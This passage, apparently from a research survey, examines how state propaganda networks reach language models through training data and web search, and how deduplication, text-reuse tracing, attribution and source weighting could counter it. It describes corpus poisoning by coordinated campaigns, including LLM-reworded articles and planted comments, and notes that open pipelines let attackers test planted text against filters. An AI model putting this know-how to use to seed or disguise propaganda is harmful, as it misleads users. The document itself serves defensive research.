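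Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is data voids, subjects on which reputable sources have published so little that a search finds mostly unreliable ones. Their study is small. It used 13 English prompts on a single day, and its 416 answers are much less informative than answers to 416 different prompts would be. It also can't rule out an effect of training, since a model could learn a claim from Pravda pages and repeat it without linking to them.

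The two explanations are compatible, because an influence network can deliberately fill a gap in coverage. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some of these data voids may be artificial. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard report, later focused on data voids in *AI and Data Voids* (2025).

The choice of questions also explains much of the disagreement over how often chatbots repeat propaganda. The table compares four audits, which define repetition somewhat differently. The third is a study by the think tank Demos, which Nilsson-Julien (2026) describes in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. The fourth is *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI).

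| Audit | Questions about | Answers that repeated or supported the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | A mix of widely debunked and very specific claims | 5% |
| Demos | 50 lurid claims from one sanctioned organization | 16.6% |
| GDI | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |

GDI chose its questions because it already knew that Kremlin-aligned sites dominated the subject, so the 70% rate does not represent what an ordinary user would encounter. Of the answers that repeated the claim, 60% of Claude's and 20% of Mistral's also flagged or contradicted it. Of all 128 answers from each model, about 20% of Claude's and about 34% of Mistral's presented the claim as true.

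One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral's eight answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact, so a single answer would have been a poor measure of how the model tends to answer.

Data voids also limit how much deduplication can help in training. If nobody has rebutted a false report, removing duplicate copies of it may make a model less likely to learn the claim, but all the remaining text on the subject in the corpus still supports it.

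Deduplicating the training corpus helps even less when an assistant searches the web. If a developer removed every copy of the Volnoye report before pretraining, an assistant would still find it online when someone asked. GDI tried blocking a list of 191 sites in the search itself. In 34 matched pairs of answers from Claude, listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 and 13), though GDI says the sample was too small to show a difference. Unlisted sites may have carried the same claims, as happened with RT's articles.

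Claude's answer about Volnoye suggests another approach, which is to recognize when several reports have a single origin. Claude said that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the defence ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation. Comparing the reports' wording might not have revealed their shared origin, since Sputnik and TASS can each write their own story about one ministry statement.

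## Tracing copied news stories back to one origin

Deduplication and text-reuse software both search for shared wording. Developers deduplicate a corpus to find pages to delete, and they usually discard the rest of the information. Historians use text-reuse software to learn which passages people copied, who printed them and where they came from, so it keeps every copy and records how the copies are related. A developer with such a record could see that a thousand articles about an event all derive from a single report. This tracing works well for reprinted and lightly edited news, but it mostly fails on thoroughly reworded articles.

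### How passim finds reprinted passages

Smith, Cordell and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting and Modeling Local Text Reuse*, describe the method behind passim, an open-source program for tracing copied passages. They applied it to 41,829 issues of American newspapers from before the Civil War, when editors freely reprinted each other's stories, poems and jokes. The scanned text had no breaks between articles, so each document was a whole issue, and a reprinted story was a small part of it. Comparing whole documents would miss such a story, just as it missed the comments planted on web pages.

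The program first indexes every short run of words, along with the newspaper issues in which it occurs. Runs of five to seven words worked reasonably well. The program ignores runs that occur only once, repeats within the same newspaper (mostly adverts and mastheads), and runs so common that they are probably stock phrases.

Next, it uses the index to choose which pairs of issues to compare. Of about 875 million possible pairs, only about 6 million shared enough seven-word runs to become candidates.

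The program then aligns the two texts in each candidate pair, using the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to compare genetic sequences. Each pair of matching characters adds 2 points and each mismatch subtracts 1. Starting a gap, where one text has something the other lacks, costs 5 points, and each further character in the gap costs half a point. The algorithm looks for the stretch with the highest total. Suppose two papers print the same 300-character paragraph, but one editor inserts a phrase of 21 characters. The score is

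300 × 2 − 5 − 20 × 0.5 = 585

The insertion costs only 15 points out of 600, so the program treats the paragraph as one copied passage.

Finally, it merges linked pairs of passages into clusters, much as FineWeb's developers did with near-duplicate pages.

Smith and colleagues point out that missing some copies is acceptable for a web crawler because it only makes the index larger. For a historian, missed copies make the findings wrong. Many web systems save memory by keeping at most one in every fifty word sequences, which works poorly when the copied passage is short.

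The current version of *passim* also infers which earlier passage each passage was copied from. By default, however, it ignores character sequences found in more than 100 documents, so a statement printed word for word on 1,000 sites would produce no candidate pairs. To study mass copying, an investigator would have to raise that limit, or merge the exact copies first and keep a count of them.

Small edits can help reconstruct the route a text took. Smith and colleagues show four printings of a temperance story in which a man walks "backwards" in the two earliest and "backward" in the two latest, which suggests that the later pair share an ancestor. Reprinting can also reveal connections between editors. The program found that a Vermont newspaper and an Ohio newspaper shared an unusual amount of text, and the researchers discovered that their editors were brothers-in-law. Researchers could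 look for undisclosed links between news sites in the same way.

But much shared text carries no message. Smith and colleagues also ran the method on bills in the US Congress and labelled 3,400 of the matches by hand. Only about 16% involved a shared policy idea, and most of the rest were boilerplate, such as definitions and effective dates.

### How many copies do these methods miss?

Measuring how many copies a method misses requires a collection in which people have already found them all. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues built one from American newspapers in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022). Newspapers print a wire story within a few days or not at all, so annotators only had to search a narrow range of dates. They read every front-page article in the collection from four days in 1930, 1955 and 1974 and grouped those that came from the same original. With additional training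 examples, the dataset has 27,210 articles from 973 newspapers and 122,876 pairs of duplicates. When two annotators labelled the same pairs, they agreed on 98.1%.

Silcock and colleagues count two articles as duplicates if they come from the same source article, however heavily an editor cut them or a scanner garbled them. Two agencies' reports on the same fire don't count, nor do two articles that share a quotation, or a story and its later update.

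Duplicates under this definition often share little wording. Their average Jaccard similarity was 0.23 for five-word sequences, and at that level the 14-band MinHash setting described earlier would catch about one pair in 9,000. Almost a fifth of the pairs shared no run of ten words. Scanning errors, which most web pages don't have, account for a lot of this, but editors had also shortened many of the articles.

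The table gives each method's adjusted Rand index, which measures how closely its groups match the annotators' groups. A score of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | Both test years | 1930 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing (MinHash) | 73.7 | 57.8 | 85.7 |
| Full comparison of word sequences | 75.0 | 44.7 | 88.6 |
| Embeddings trained on labelled duplicates | 91.5 | 86.1 | 95.7 |
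| Embeddings, then a model that reads both articles together | 93.7 | 90.4 | 96.7 |

Silcock and colleagues further trained a general-purpose embedding model on labelled pairs, so that articles from the same source moved closer together and other articles moved apart. Without this training, the model scored 70.0, worse than hashing. Similarity of meaning was a poor guide to common origin in this test, which is a concern for anyone planning to use general-purpose embeddings to remove reworded news.

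Of 50 pairs that the trained model wrongly matched, 48 were separate articles about the same story, either from different agencies or from one agency that had covered the story twice. Anyone who used the model to count independent reports would therefore tend to count too few. Silcock and colleagues don't give the share of all independent reports that the model merged this way, the figure a corpus developer would most need.

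Hashing did much better on the cleaner scans from 1974, but on web text it still found far fewer duplicates than the embedding model. Silcock and colleagues compared the two methods on the roughly 13 million news articles in C4. The embedding model found 323,913 clusters of duplicates containing 902,019 articles, while hashing found 30,844 clusters containing 81,994. The researchers checked 50 of the clusters that only the embedding model had found, and 20% were wrong, often because they contained updated versions of a story. Of the clusters that only hashing had found, 44% were wrong.

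The tenfold difference is partly due to the strict threshold used for hashing. Silcock and colleagues required a similarity of 0.8 on ten-word sequences because the looser setting they had used on old newspapers produced too many false matches. But corpus developers use similarly strict thresholds, so the comparison is a fair indication of the duplicates they leave in.

The computation is manageable. Deduplicating 10 million articles took under 12 hours on one graphics processor, including 8 hours 39 minutes to compute the embeddings. At the same speed, computing embeddings for 10 billion documents would take about a year on one processor, or a day on 360. Finding the close pairs would take extra time and would need a shortcut at that scale.

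### Copying in ordinary online news

To judge whether mass copying is suspicious, one has to know how much news outlets ordinarily copy. In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017) collected the articles that 86 French news outlets published online in 2013, along with Reuters' dispatches in French. They grouped articles about the same event and searched each one for passages of at least 100 characters that were identical to text in earlier articles from its group.

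A third of the 2.55 million documents belonged to an event with more than ten articles. Only 32.6% of the text in these documents was original. More than half of them were less than 20% original, though 22% contained no copied text. Much of the other two-thirds was local news, which other outlets had less reason to copy. The method doesn't detect rewording, so the true amount of borrowing in event coverage must be higher.

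Most of the copying was legitimate. The average article took 61% of its text from other organizations, but only 15.9% from organizations other than news agencies, whose clients pay for the right to reprint. For a quarter of events, a second outlet published within about four minutes of the first, partly because some sites post agency stories automatically. So hundreds of identical articles can appear within minutes without anyone coordinating them for political ends.

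A missing credit is also weak evidence that a story is original, because only 3.4% of documents, excluding agency copy, named the competitor whose text they had used.

Cagé and colleagues could not always tell where a passage came from, even with exact publication times. They attributed it to the earliest article that contained it, but acknowledged that later outlets might have copied it from somewhere else. If a ministry emails a press release to every newsroom, the first newspaper to publish it will look like the source. The researchers therefore had assistants classify all 25,215 events by hand. In 84.5% of them, the information was already public, for example because it came from the government, the police or a company. Only 7% began with an outlet's own exclusive reporting.

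Citations sometimes reveal a story's origin when shared wording doesn't. Other outlets often named the investigative site Mediapart as their source but rarely copied its text. Cagé and colleagues suggest that competitors had to rewrite its articles because of their length. A tracing program could therefore search for phrases such as "as Mediapart revealed" as well as for shared passages.

### Government scripts and rewritten articles

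Waight, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*, had to distinguish ordinary reprinting from state-ordered reprinting. They define scripted propaganda as "the coerced reprinting of lightly adapted government-authored articles in newspapers". Shared wording can show that newspapers printed versions of the same article, but newspapers that buy the same agency copy would also match. Their method therefore relies on the "footprints" that the government leaves when it intervenes in the media.

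The number of copies also could not have shown that the state was involved, since dozens of newspapers can carry a popular agency story on the same day. These articles are useful as a reference collection because there is evidence of state involvement, and the later search of CulturaX depended on that evidence.

According to SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, a Stanford research brief on the study, 80% of Communist Party newspapers carried scripted articles almost daily. Scripted articles rose from 7% of front-page articles in 2012 to 20% in 2021. They also made up about a tenth of the articles on the home page of Sina.com, a commercial news portal. Newspapers reprinted the scripts more exactly over the decade, which should make the newer ones easier to deduplicate.

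Scripts are not always false or obviously political. About 4% dealt with seemingly neutral matters of daily life, and 20% with crime and crises. *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* includes a case study of how the government used scripts to shape, constrain and delay information during COVID-19. Counting copies can't reveal a delay, because there is no text to count until an article is published.

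A campaign can also use a language model to rewrite stories. For *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites linked to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. One site had accidentally published a model-generated checklist of how the model had followed its instructions. According to the checklist, the model had changed the language "without directly copying original phrasing or structure", removed every mention of other media, and added criticism of Emmanuel Macron and praise for Vladimir Putin.

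Excluding duplicates, nearly 10% of the campaign's articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in a sample of the mainstream French press. About 90% of the campaign's articles therefore fell below this level of overlap. Passim could link some of those through shorter shared passages, but many would probably still look unrelated. Accidental traces of machine generation, such as stray comments from a model, were more useful. Icard and colleagues found them on 50 of the 84 sites.

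The operators had fed existing press articles into the model. Tracing the wording of one of these texts might therefore lead back to a reputable newspaper whose reporting they had distorted, rather than to the source of the added political message.

### From a model's answer to its training data

Even finding every copy of a false story in a model's training corpus does not prove that those copies caused the model to repeat it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that makes it easy to check whether the copies are there. The tool searches all 4.6 trillion tokens on which an open OLMo model trained and shows which parts of an answer occur there word for word.

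OLMoTrace uses infini-gram, a search engine based on the same kind of sorted list of suffixes as suffix-array deduplication. OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that occur in the training data, keeping each stretch within one sentence. It selects the most distinctive stretches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks those documents by how many important words they share with the prompt and the answer. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

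If a stretch of text occurs in more than ten documents, the program shows ten of them, picked at random. If a ministry's sentence occurs in 1,000 documents, the ministry's own page has a 1% chance of being shown.

Liu and colleagues say that users should not assume the documents OLMoTrace matches to an answer caused it. In one of their examples, a model's answer includes the phrase "was built for the 1962 World Fair", about the Space Needle, and the same words occur in at least ten training documents. Deleting any one of those documents would almost certainly leave the answer unchanged. The model could also have learned the fact from sentences that word it differently, which OLMoTrace can't find. Some matches are also coincidences, because fluent writers often use the same phrases.

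To show that a document mattered, one would remove it, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed. That is far too expensive to do for every document, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions:

influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

Each g is a text's gradient, the direction in which training on that text moves the model's parameters. H describes how the loss curves around the trained model, and its inverse corrects for the loss being more sensitive to some parameter changes than to others. A large positive result means that removing the document should make the answer less likely. Computing H exactly is impossible for a large model, and the methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

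Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied such a method, TrackStar, to a model with 8 billion parameters and its full 160-billion-token corpus. They compared it with keyword search on 5,415 facts. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but training the model for one more step on passages TrackStar retrieved raised the probability of the right answer more. Some of TrackStar's passages did not state the fact and only reinforced common names or the kind of answer that usually fits such a question. As models grew and trained on more text, the passages that most influenced an answer were more likely to state the fact.

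Keyword search has an advantage in such tests if the question and the supporting passage use the same words. When *DATE-LM* (2025) controlled for this, influence-based methods did better than keyword search, and retraining without the examples they picked changed the model's answers the most. *DataDignity* (2026) makes the test harder by adding decoy articles on the same topic with the crucial fact removed. A tool for investigating propaganda would need to pass a test like this, or it could misidentify a rebuttal as a source of the claim.

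Other results are less encouraging. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data.

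Copies make it harder to trace a model's answer to its training data. If a model learned a claim from 1,000 identical articles, removing one of them changes almost nothing, so each has a measured influence near zero even if removing all 1,000 would reverse the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues note that testing one example at a time tends to miss such group effects, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also finds that redundancy makes attribution less accurate. A possible remedy is to use text-reuse clusters to estimate the effect of removing everything that came from one origin. No published study seems to have tried this with a coordinated narrative.

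### Counting independent origins

A developer may be able to correct an imbalance before training by counting the independent origins on each side of a dispute instead of the pages. This doesn't require explaining any particular answer. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this method.

A news agency corrects a false story, and 1,000 sites print the correction word for word. The people behind the false story publish 100 thoroughly reworded versions of it.

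| What the developer counts | Correction | False story |
|---|---|---|
| Every page | 1,000 | 100 |
| Pages left after removing exact and near copies | 1 | 100 |
| Origins, if tracing links all 100 rewordings | 1 | 1 |
| Origins, if tracing links only 10 of the rewordings | 1 | 91 |

Before deduplication, the correction leads 10 to 1. Afterwards it trails 1 to 100, because the newspapers copied the text faithfully while the campaign reworded its story. Counting origins gives 1 to 1, but only if the tracing works. In the last row, the program links ten of the 100 rewordings to one origin and counts the other 90 separately. This is roughly what might happen if it could only link articles that overlap as much as the most repetitive tenth of the Storm-1516 articles.

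The opposite error, merging separate reports on the same event, would hurt the correction. If two more agencies had checked the story themselves and reached the same conclusion, the correct count would be 3 to 1 in the correction's favor, but a model that made this error, as Silcock and colleagues' model sometimes did, could turn it back into 1 to 1. A program that merges too readily could even put the correction and the false story in the same cluster.

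When 1,000 editors choose to print an agency's correction, their agreement probably adds some evidence to the agency's own report, though less than 1,000 separate investigations would. Some of the editors may have checked the correction, and any of them could have declined to run it. If a government had ordered them to print it, their agreement would add no evidence. The text is identical in both cases, so the value of the copies as evidence depends on whether the editors were free to refuse.

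Public-health advice shows the same difficulty. During a cholera outbreak, a health ministry might send every news site the same instructions for treating drinking water, and they might all publish them within the hour without naming the ministry. Exact copying is desirable here because a mistake in rewording the chlorine dose could be dangerous. If the ministry instead sent out a denial that there was any cholera, the sites could publish it the same way, and Passim would find one cluster and one apparent origin in both cases.

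To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know who wrote the text, whether editors could refuse it and whether readers could see where it came from. Ownership records, leaked instructions and credits can answer some of these questions. Someone has to check separately whether there is cholera. Deciding how much weight each origin should have in training makes sense only after that.

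## Giving sources different weights or labels

A developer who can't trace every copy of a story can still block some sites, cap how many pages each site contributes, repeat trusted collections, score pages for quality, or label each text with its source. Weighting sources can greatly change the balance between a repeated claim and its rebuttals, but it works best when the developer already knows which sites to trust. Labels can make a model learn more from one source than from another, but the experiments on them used invented facts and general benchmarks, and none seems to have tested a contested political claim.

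### Blocking, capping and repeating

Blocking a site gives its pages a weight of 0 in training, and repeating a trusted collection five times gives its pages a weight of 5. The effect on a claim depends on which sources the pages for and against it come from.

In the invented example below, 1,000 pages make a false claim. Known state sites host 122 of them, and the other 878 are each on a different small site. Another 100 pages contradict the claim, 60 in one large newspaper and 40 on small sites.

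| Rule | Weight for the claim | Weight against | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1,000 | 100 | 9.1% |
| Block the state sites | 878 | 100 | 10.2% |
| Keep a third of the pages on every large site | 919 | 60 | 6.1% |
| Count the newspaper five times | 1,000 | 340 | 25.4% |

The cap backfires because most of the rebuttals, unlike most of the campaign, are on one large site. Repeating the newspaper helps most, since the developer has to identify only one good source instead of 878 bad ones. But if the list of trusted sites also included the state sites, the rebuttals' share would be 18.6%.

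Pages are spread unevenly across sites in real corpora, which limits what a per-site cap can do. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 2% of the sites in DCLM-Baseline have more than 100 pages each, and that these sites hold 65% of the data. A cap of 100 pages per site would leave the other 98% of sites untouched. If the Pravda network's 40,000 archived English pages were spread evenly over its roughly 150 sites, the cap would cut them to 15,000, and the operators could avoid it entirely by spreading the pages over 400 sites.

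A per-site cap also requires a definition of "site". BlogSpot and WordPress supply more political documents than any other domain in the corpora that Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* If all BlogSpot blogs count as one site, a cap discards text from thousands of unrelated authors, but if each blog counts separately, a campaign can avoid the cap by opening more blogs.

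### Site lists and the Chinese evidence

In CulturaX's Chinese text, only 12.2% of the documents that matched state-coordinated news came from known government or news domains, so a list of official sites would miss most of them. Blocking all of those domains would remove about 380,000 of the 3.1 million matches, but also about 14 million documents that don't match, including any independent journalism on the listed news sites. The share of Chinese documents that match would fall only from 1.64% to 1.56%.

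Even a list that caught twice as many matches would miss three quarters of the total. Blocking should work better against a site that publishes original articles few others copy, which may be true of Reliable Recent News. It works badly against RT, whose articles reappear on hundreds of other domains.

A developer who has the state articles could instead search for their wording and lower the weight of any page that contains it, whoever hosts the page. That would reach the other 88% of matches, but it would also penalize reporters who quote an official statement to dispute it.

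### Quality scores as weights

Many developers weight pages by a quality score, though most don't rate sites for reliability. Olmo 3's developers trained a fastText classifier, a simple program that scores a page from its wording, to distinguish "good" text from "bad". The good examples were chatbot conversations and instructions, plus answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and the bad examples were a sample of ordinary web text. The developers then repeated the best-scoring pages within each topic, including politics. In their example, they discard the lowest-scoring 40% of a topic and use the top 5% seven times.

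Overall, they drew 4.51 trillion tokens from a web pool of 8.14 trillion, so each token appeared 0.55 times on average. A page in the top tier could therefore appear almost 13 times as often as the average page.

The classifier's training did not distinguish true text from false, or independent reporting from copies. A state news agency's explainer on a new law may read much like a good forum answer, while a witness's hurried post about a protest may not. If, in the example above, the newspaper and all the campaign's pages reach the top tier and the small sites' rebuttals fall in the bottom 40%, the share against the claim drops from 9.1% to 5.7%. Campaigns that use language models to write their articles may have a further advantage, because language models also wrote much of the "good" set.

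Nobody seems to have measured how classifiers score state news. The test would be easy to run because the Olmo 3 classifier is public. Researchers could run it on English articles about the same events from state and independent outlets, then compare which tiers the articles fall into.

The closest measurement is of political leaning in the training data of OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor. Ceron and colleagues sampled documents from Dolma, the broad corpus used for most of OLMo 2's pretraining, and from Dolmino, the more strictly filtered corpus used at the end. They used a language model to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, then looked at the largest sources.

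| | Dolma | Dolmino |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning documents | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| Right-leaning documents | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Left-leaning documents from highly ranked news outlets | 11% | 14% |
| Right-leaning documents from highly ranked news outlets | 7% | 1% |
| Left-leaning documents from blogs | 12% | 7% |
| Right-leaning documents from blogs | 17% | 21% |

The right-leaning sources differ greatly between Dolma and Dolmino, though the balance between left and right changed little. Dolma includes some text from *National Review* and *The Telegraph*. In Dolmino, nearly all the right-leaning text comes from blogs, and two fundamentalist Christian sites, the Institute for Creation Research and Conservapedia, are more prominent than the conservative site Townhall. Stricter selection evidently did not favour the more established sources on both sides. Filtering may not be the only cause, because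 the two corpora also draw on different collections.

The absolute figures need more caution. In a validation test on news articles, the classifier mistook 14.1% of neutral articles for left-leaning and 5.5% for right-leaning. This 2.6 to 1 ratio is close to the 2.8 to 1 found in Dolma, so misclassified neutral text could account for much of the apparent imbalance.

Ceron and colleagues also found a strong correlation (0.87) across policy issues between the stances in training data and those of the resulting models. This is only a correlation, but it gives developers some reason to check how a quality score affects political text.

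### Separate weights for comments

Comments are a special case because someone other than the site's owner writes them. Graf and colleagues propose both handling comments separately and giving less weight to every page open to anonymous posting. Neither measure has been tested, but handling comments separately looks better.

In their sample, 85.2% of the pages with comments run on WordPress, so rules written for its page layout could find most comments without affecting the articles. Lowering the weight of whole pages would affect only about 0.8% of crawled pages, by their counts. But it would penalize the host's article for what a stranger might post under it, and would probably affect mostly small blogs and local sites that never changed their default settings. Neither measure affects propaganda that a newspaper prints as its own article.

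### Labels in training

Labeling sources keeps every page in the corpus and lets the model learn to treat the sources differently. In a 2024 follow-up to their work on invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li took one eighth of the training tokens from "useful" biographies, whose facts each appeared 100 times during training. The rest came from "junk" biographies of 100 million other people, so many that each appeared less than once on average. The junk reduced the useful knowledge stored per parameter by a factor of 20. When Allen-Zhu and Li put one special token at the start of every useful biography, the reduction was only a factor of 2. With the token and 300 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored as much useful knowledge as it had from 100 exposures without junk.

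"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3" compares the token marking its useful biographies to a site name such as wikipedia.org, and concludes that models can detect on their own which sites are rich in knowledge. But the useful biographies were no truer than the junk, and the only difference was that their facts were repeated. A campaign's claims are repeated too, so a model that learned to prioritize sites this way might prioritize a network of sites that all repeat one story.

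*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of reliability more directly. The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases ("xyz is Cleopatra") and on questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as source labels. Definitions with the first label always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second never did. The researchers then trained the model on correct definitions of new aliases, without any questions. The model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions carried the reliable source's label.

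The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. It first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It weakened as the batch size grew, so it may not carry over fully to pretraining. When the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a label it had never seen than on those from the reliable source, which complicates the idea that it had learned to trust that source. The researchers could not explain this result.

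In a variant, the reliable source was right 95% of the time and the other source wrong 95% of the time. The model then relied more on the label than on whether a particular definition fitted the answers. It thus favored occasional false statements from a usually accurate source over true ones from a usually inaccurate source. A model could learn to rely on state news agencies because they publish plenty of accurate routine news. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also warn that widespread conspiracy theories could seem reliable because so much text agrees with them.

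Gao and colleagues trained on real web pages and, for the first 90% of training, put each page's real domain name before its text. They computed the loss only on the text. They left the names out for the last 10%, because a model trained only on pages with domain names did badly without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score.

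Replacing every domain name with a random string gave exactly the same average, so the benefit came from marking which pages belong together, not from what the names mean. Labels made from a page's topic worked about as well. With domain labels, each of a campaign's sites would get its own label, so the labels wouldn't show that the sites have one owner. A developer who had traced the sites to one network could give them all the same label, though nobody seems to have tried this.

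The labels also gave the researchers some control over the finished model. It scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when they put the address of a trivia site before each question, and 53.6% when they used the address of the message board 4chan. Their closest test of false beliefs was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 with labels, but training on more data without labels raised it to 37.8. They ran each experiment only once, so this is weak evidence that labels protect a model from popular falsehoods.

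Whether a quality score can serve as a label is less clear. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that adding web addresses sped up training, while adding quality scores or broad topic labels did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores did help. A simple "reliable" or "unreliable" label may therefore be too coarse to speed up training, although two labels were enough to change what the model learned in the experiment with aliases.

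Researchers could test whether labels reduce the influence of a repeated claim by rerunning Churina and colleagues' experiment on false statements with source labels added. Some labels would name sources that had been accurate on other subjects. This would show whether a model needs a larger share of false statements before it switches to the false claim.

### Source names and repetition in prompts

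Most of the 2026 work on source reliability supplies the sources in the prompt instead of in training, so it is only indirect evidence about pretraining. But it shows how the effect of a source's name competes with the effect of repetition.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about invented people, places and products, each attributed to an invented source. Most models preferred government sources to newspapers, and both to individuals and social media users. When the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, all the models preferred it to the government's, although the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. When they instead named two users above a single table, the models still preferred the government's. The models evidently responded to repeated text more than to the number of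 sources.

Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but mostly not enough. Fine-tuning one small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. Even if this fine-tuning worked for every model, a preference for government sources would not protect against a campaign run by a government.

A stated reliability rating can also make a model accept errors. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports how often models adopted a wrong answer from a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The rates were 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% for Gemma, and 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3% for Claude. Deferring to a source that is right 90% of the time may be sensible, but anyone who can publish through a highly rated source benefits from its rating.

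Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether models treat reprints as confirmation. They showed models false claims about invented people, each supported by one or more news reports, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of false claims that each of three tested models accepted. None of the three is a current frontier model.

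| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 64% |
| Three identical reports from different outlets | 71% | 90% | 76% |
| The same, with a note that all are one wire story | 74% | 82% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% |
| The same, with a note that all are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 36% |

The two smaller models ignored the notes. Gemini overcorrected, accepting 64% of claims backed by one report but none backed by three reports that a note identified as one story. It also rejected true claims with that note, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of counting the sources. Attributing the reports to Reuters, AP and the BBC did not make any model more likely to accept them.

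Metales and colleagues also used the models as judges to decide which claims a small model should train on. In a simulated news stream, phi4 approved 57% of the copied false claims when it was given every report, and 33% when it was given only one from each group of detected copies. The share of true claims it approved fell only from 51% to 50%. With the copies removed, the small model learned 51% of the false claims about invented people instead of 83%. This reduction came from the judge's decisions, since extra copies made little difference once the small model trained on a claim at all.

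A detector based on shared wording found none of the copies that a language model had reworded, so it gave no protection against them. Metales and colleagues built a second detector, which flags a report that adds few names, dates or figures to those in an earlier one. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught just 17% of the articles that journalists had written from a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own, as a campaign could too.

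### Who decides which sources are reliable

The best argument for rating sources openly is that developers already weight them. They use quality classifiers, favor pages that stay online and choose which collections to repeat. These choices give some publishers more influence than others, usually without anyone considering the political effect. People can at least inspect and dispute an explicit list of ratings. The list could also record facts that are easier to establish than reliability, such as whether a government owns an outlet or can order it to print something.

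One rating per source is too crude for this, since a source's credibility depends on the claim. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites research that treats this dependence as a core limitation of such ratings. A transport ministry may be the best source on train times and the worst on why a train crashed. Weights for each combination of site and topic would help, and pipelines that already sort pages by topic could apply them.

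Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is perfect for every context. They think it is generally good to trust institutions, but point out that lobbyists or governments can capture them, and that marginalized people are sometimes more credible than the official account. A ranking that puts institutions first would do the most damage in those cases.

Rating sources would also have political side effects, though perhaps modest ones. Based on Ceron and colleagues' figures, doubling the weight of highly ranked news outlets would raise the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents from about 2.8 to 2.9 in Dolma, and from 3.1 to 3.5 in Dolmino. People who consider those outlets more accurate would accept this shift in exchange for better information, but others who think the outlets are biased would see the developer as taking sides.

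Local and minority-language publishers are most at risk. Rating companies have little reason to assess a site with a few hundred readers, so its influence would depend on the default weight for unrated sites. If a language's only online news were 50,000 pages from a state broadcaster and 500 from a community radio station, blocking the broadcaster would remove 99% of it, and the model might become worse at the language itself. Keeping the broadcaster at full weight and giving unrated sites a weight of 0.2 would leave the station with the equivalent of 100 pages against 50,000. If labels turn out to work, they would make it unnecessary to delete either source. No study seems to have measured how much local or minority-language text is lost when training data is filtered by source ratings.

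Publishing the weights would let outsiders find such problems. Ceron and colleagues could trace political text to its sources in Dolma, whose developers released the web addresses, but not in the Pile, whose metadata lacks them. Publication would also help attackers. Graf and colleagues point out that open pipelines let an adversary test planted text against the real filters, and a list of highly weighted sites that accept anonymous comments would show where to post it. They add that nobody has measured how much an attacker would gain.

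A reasonable compromise would be to publish the source weights after training, when nobody can change the model's data any more. Attackers could still use them to prepare for the next model, so the developer might withhold details of the spam filters. But a newspaper could find out how much weight its pages had received, and researchers could check whether state outlets had received more.
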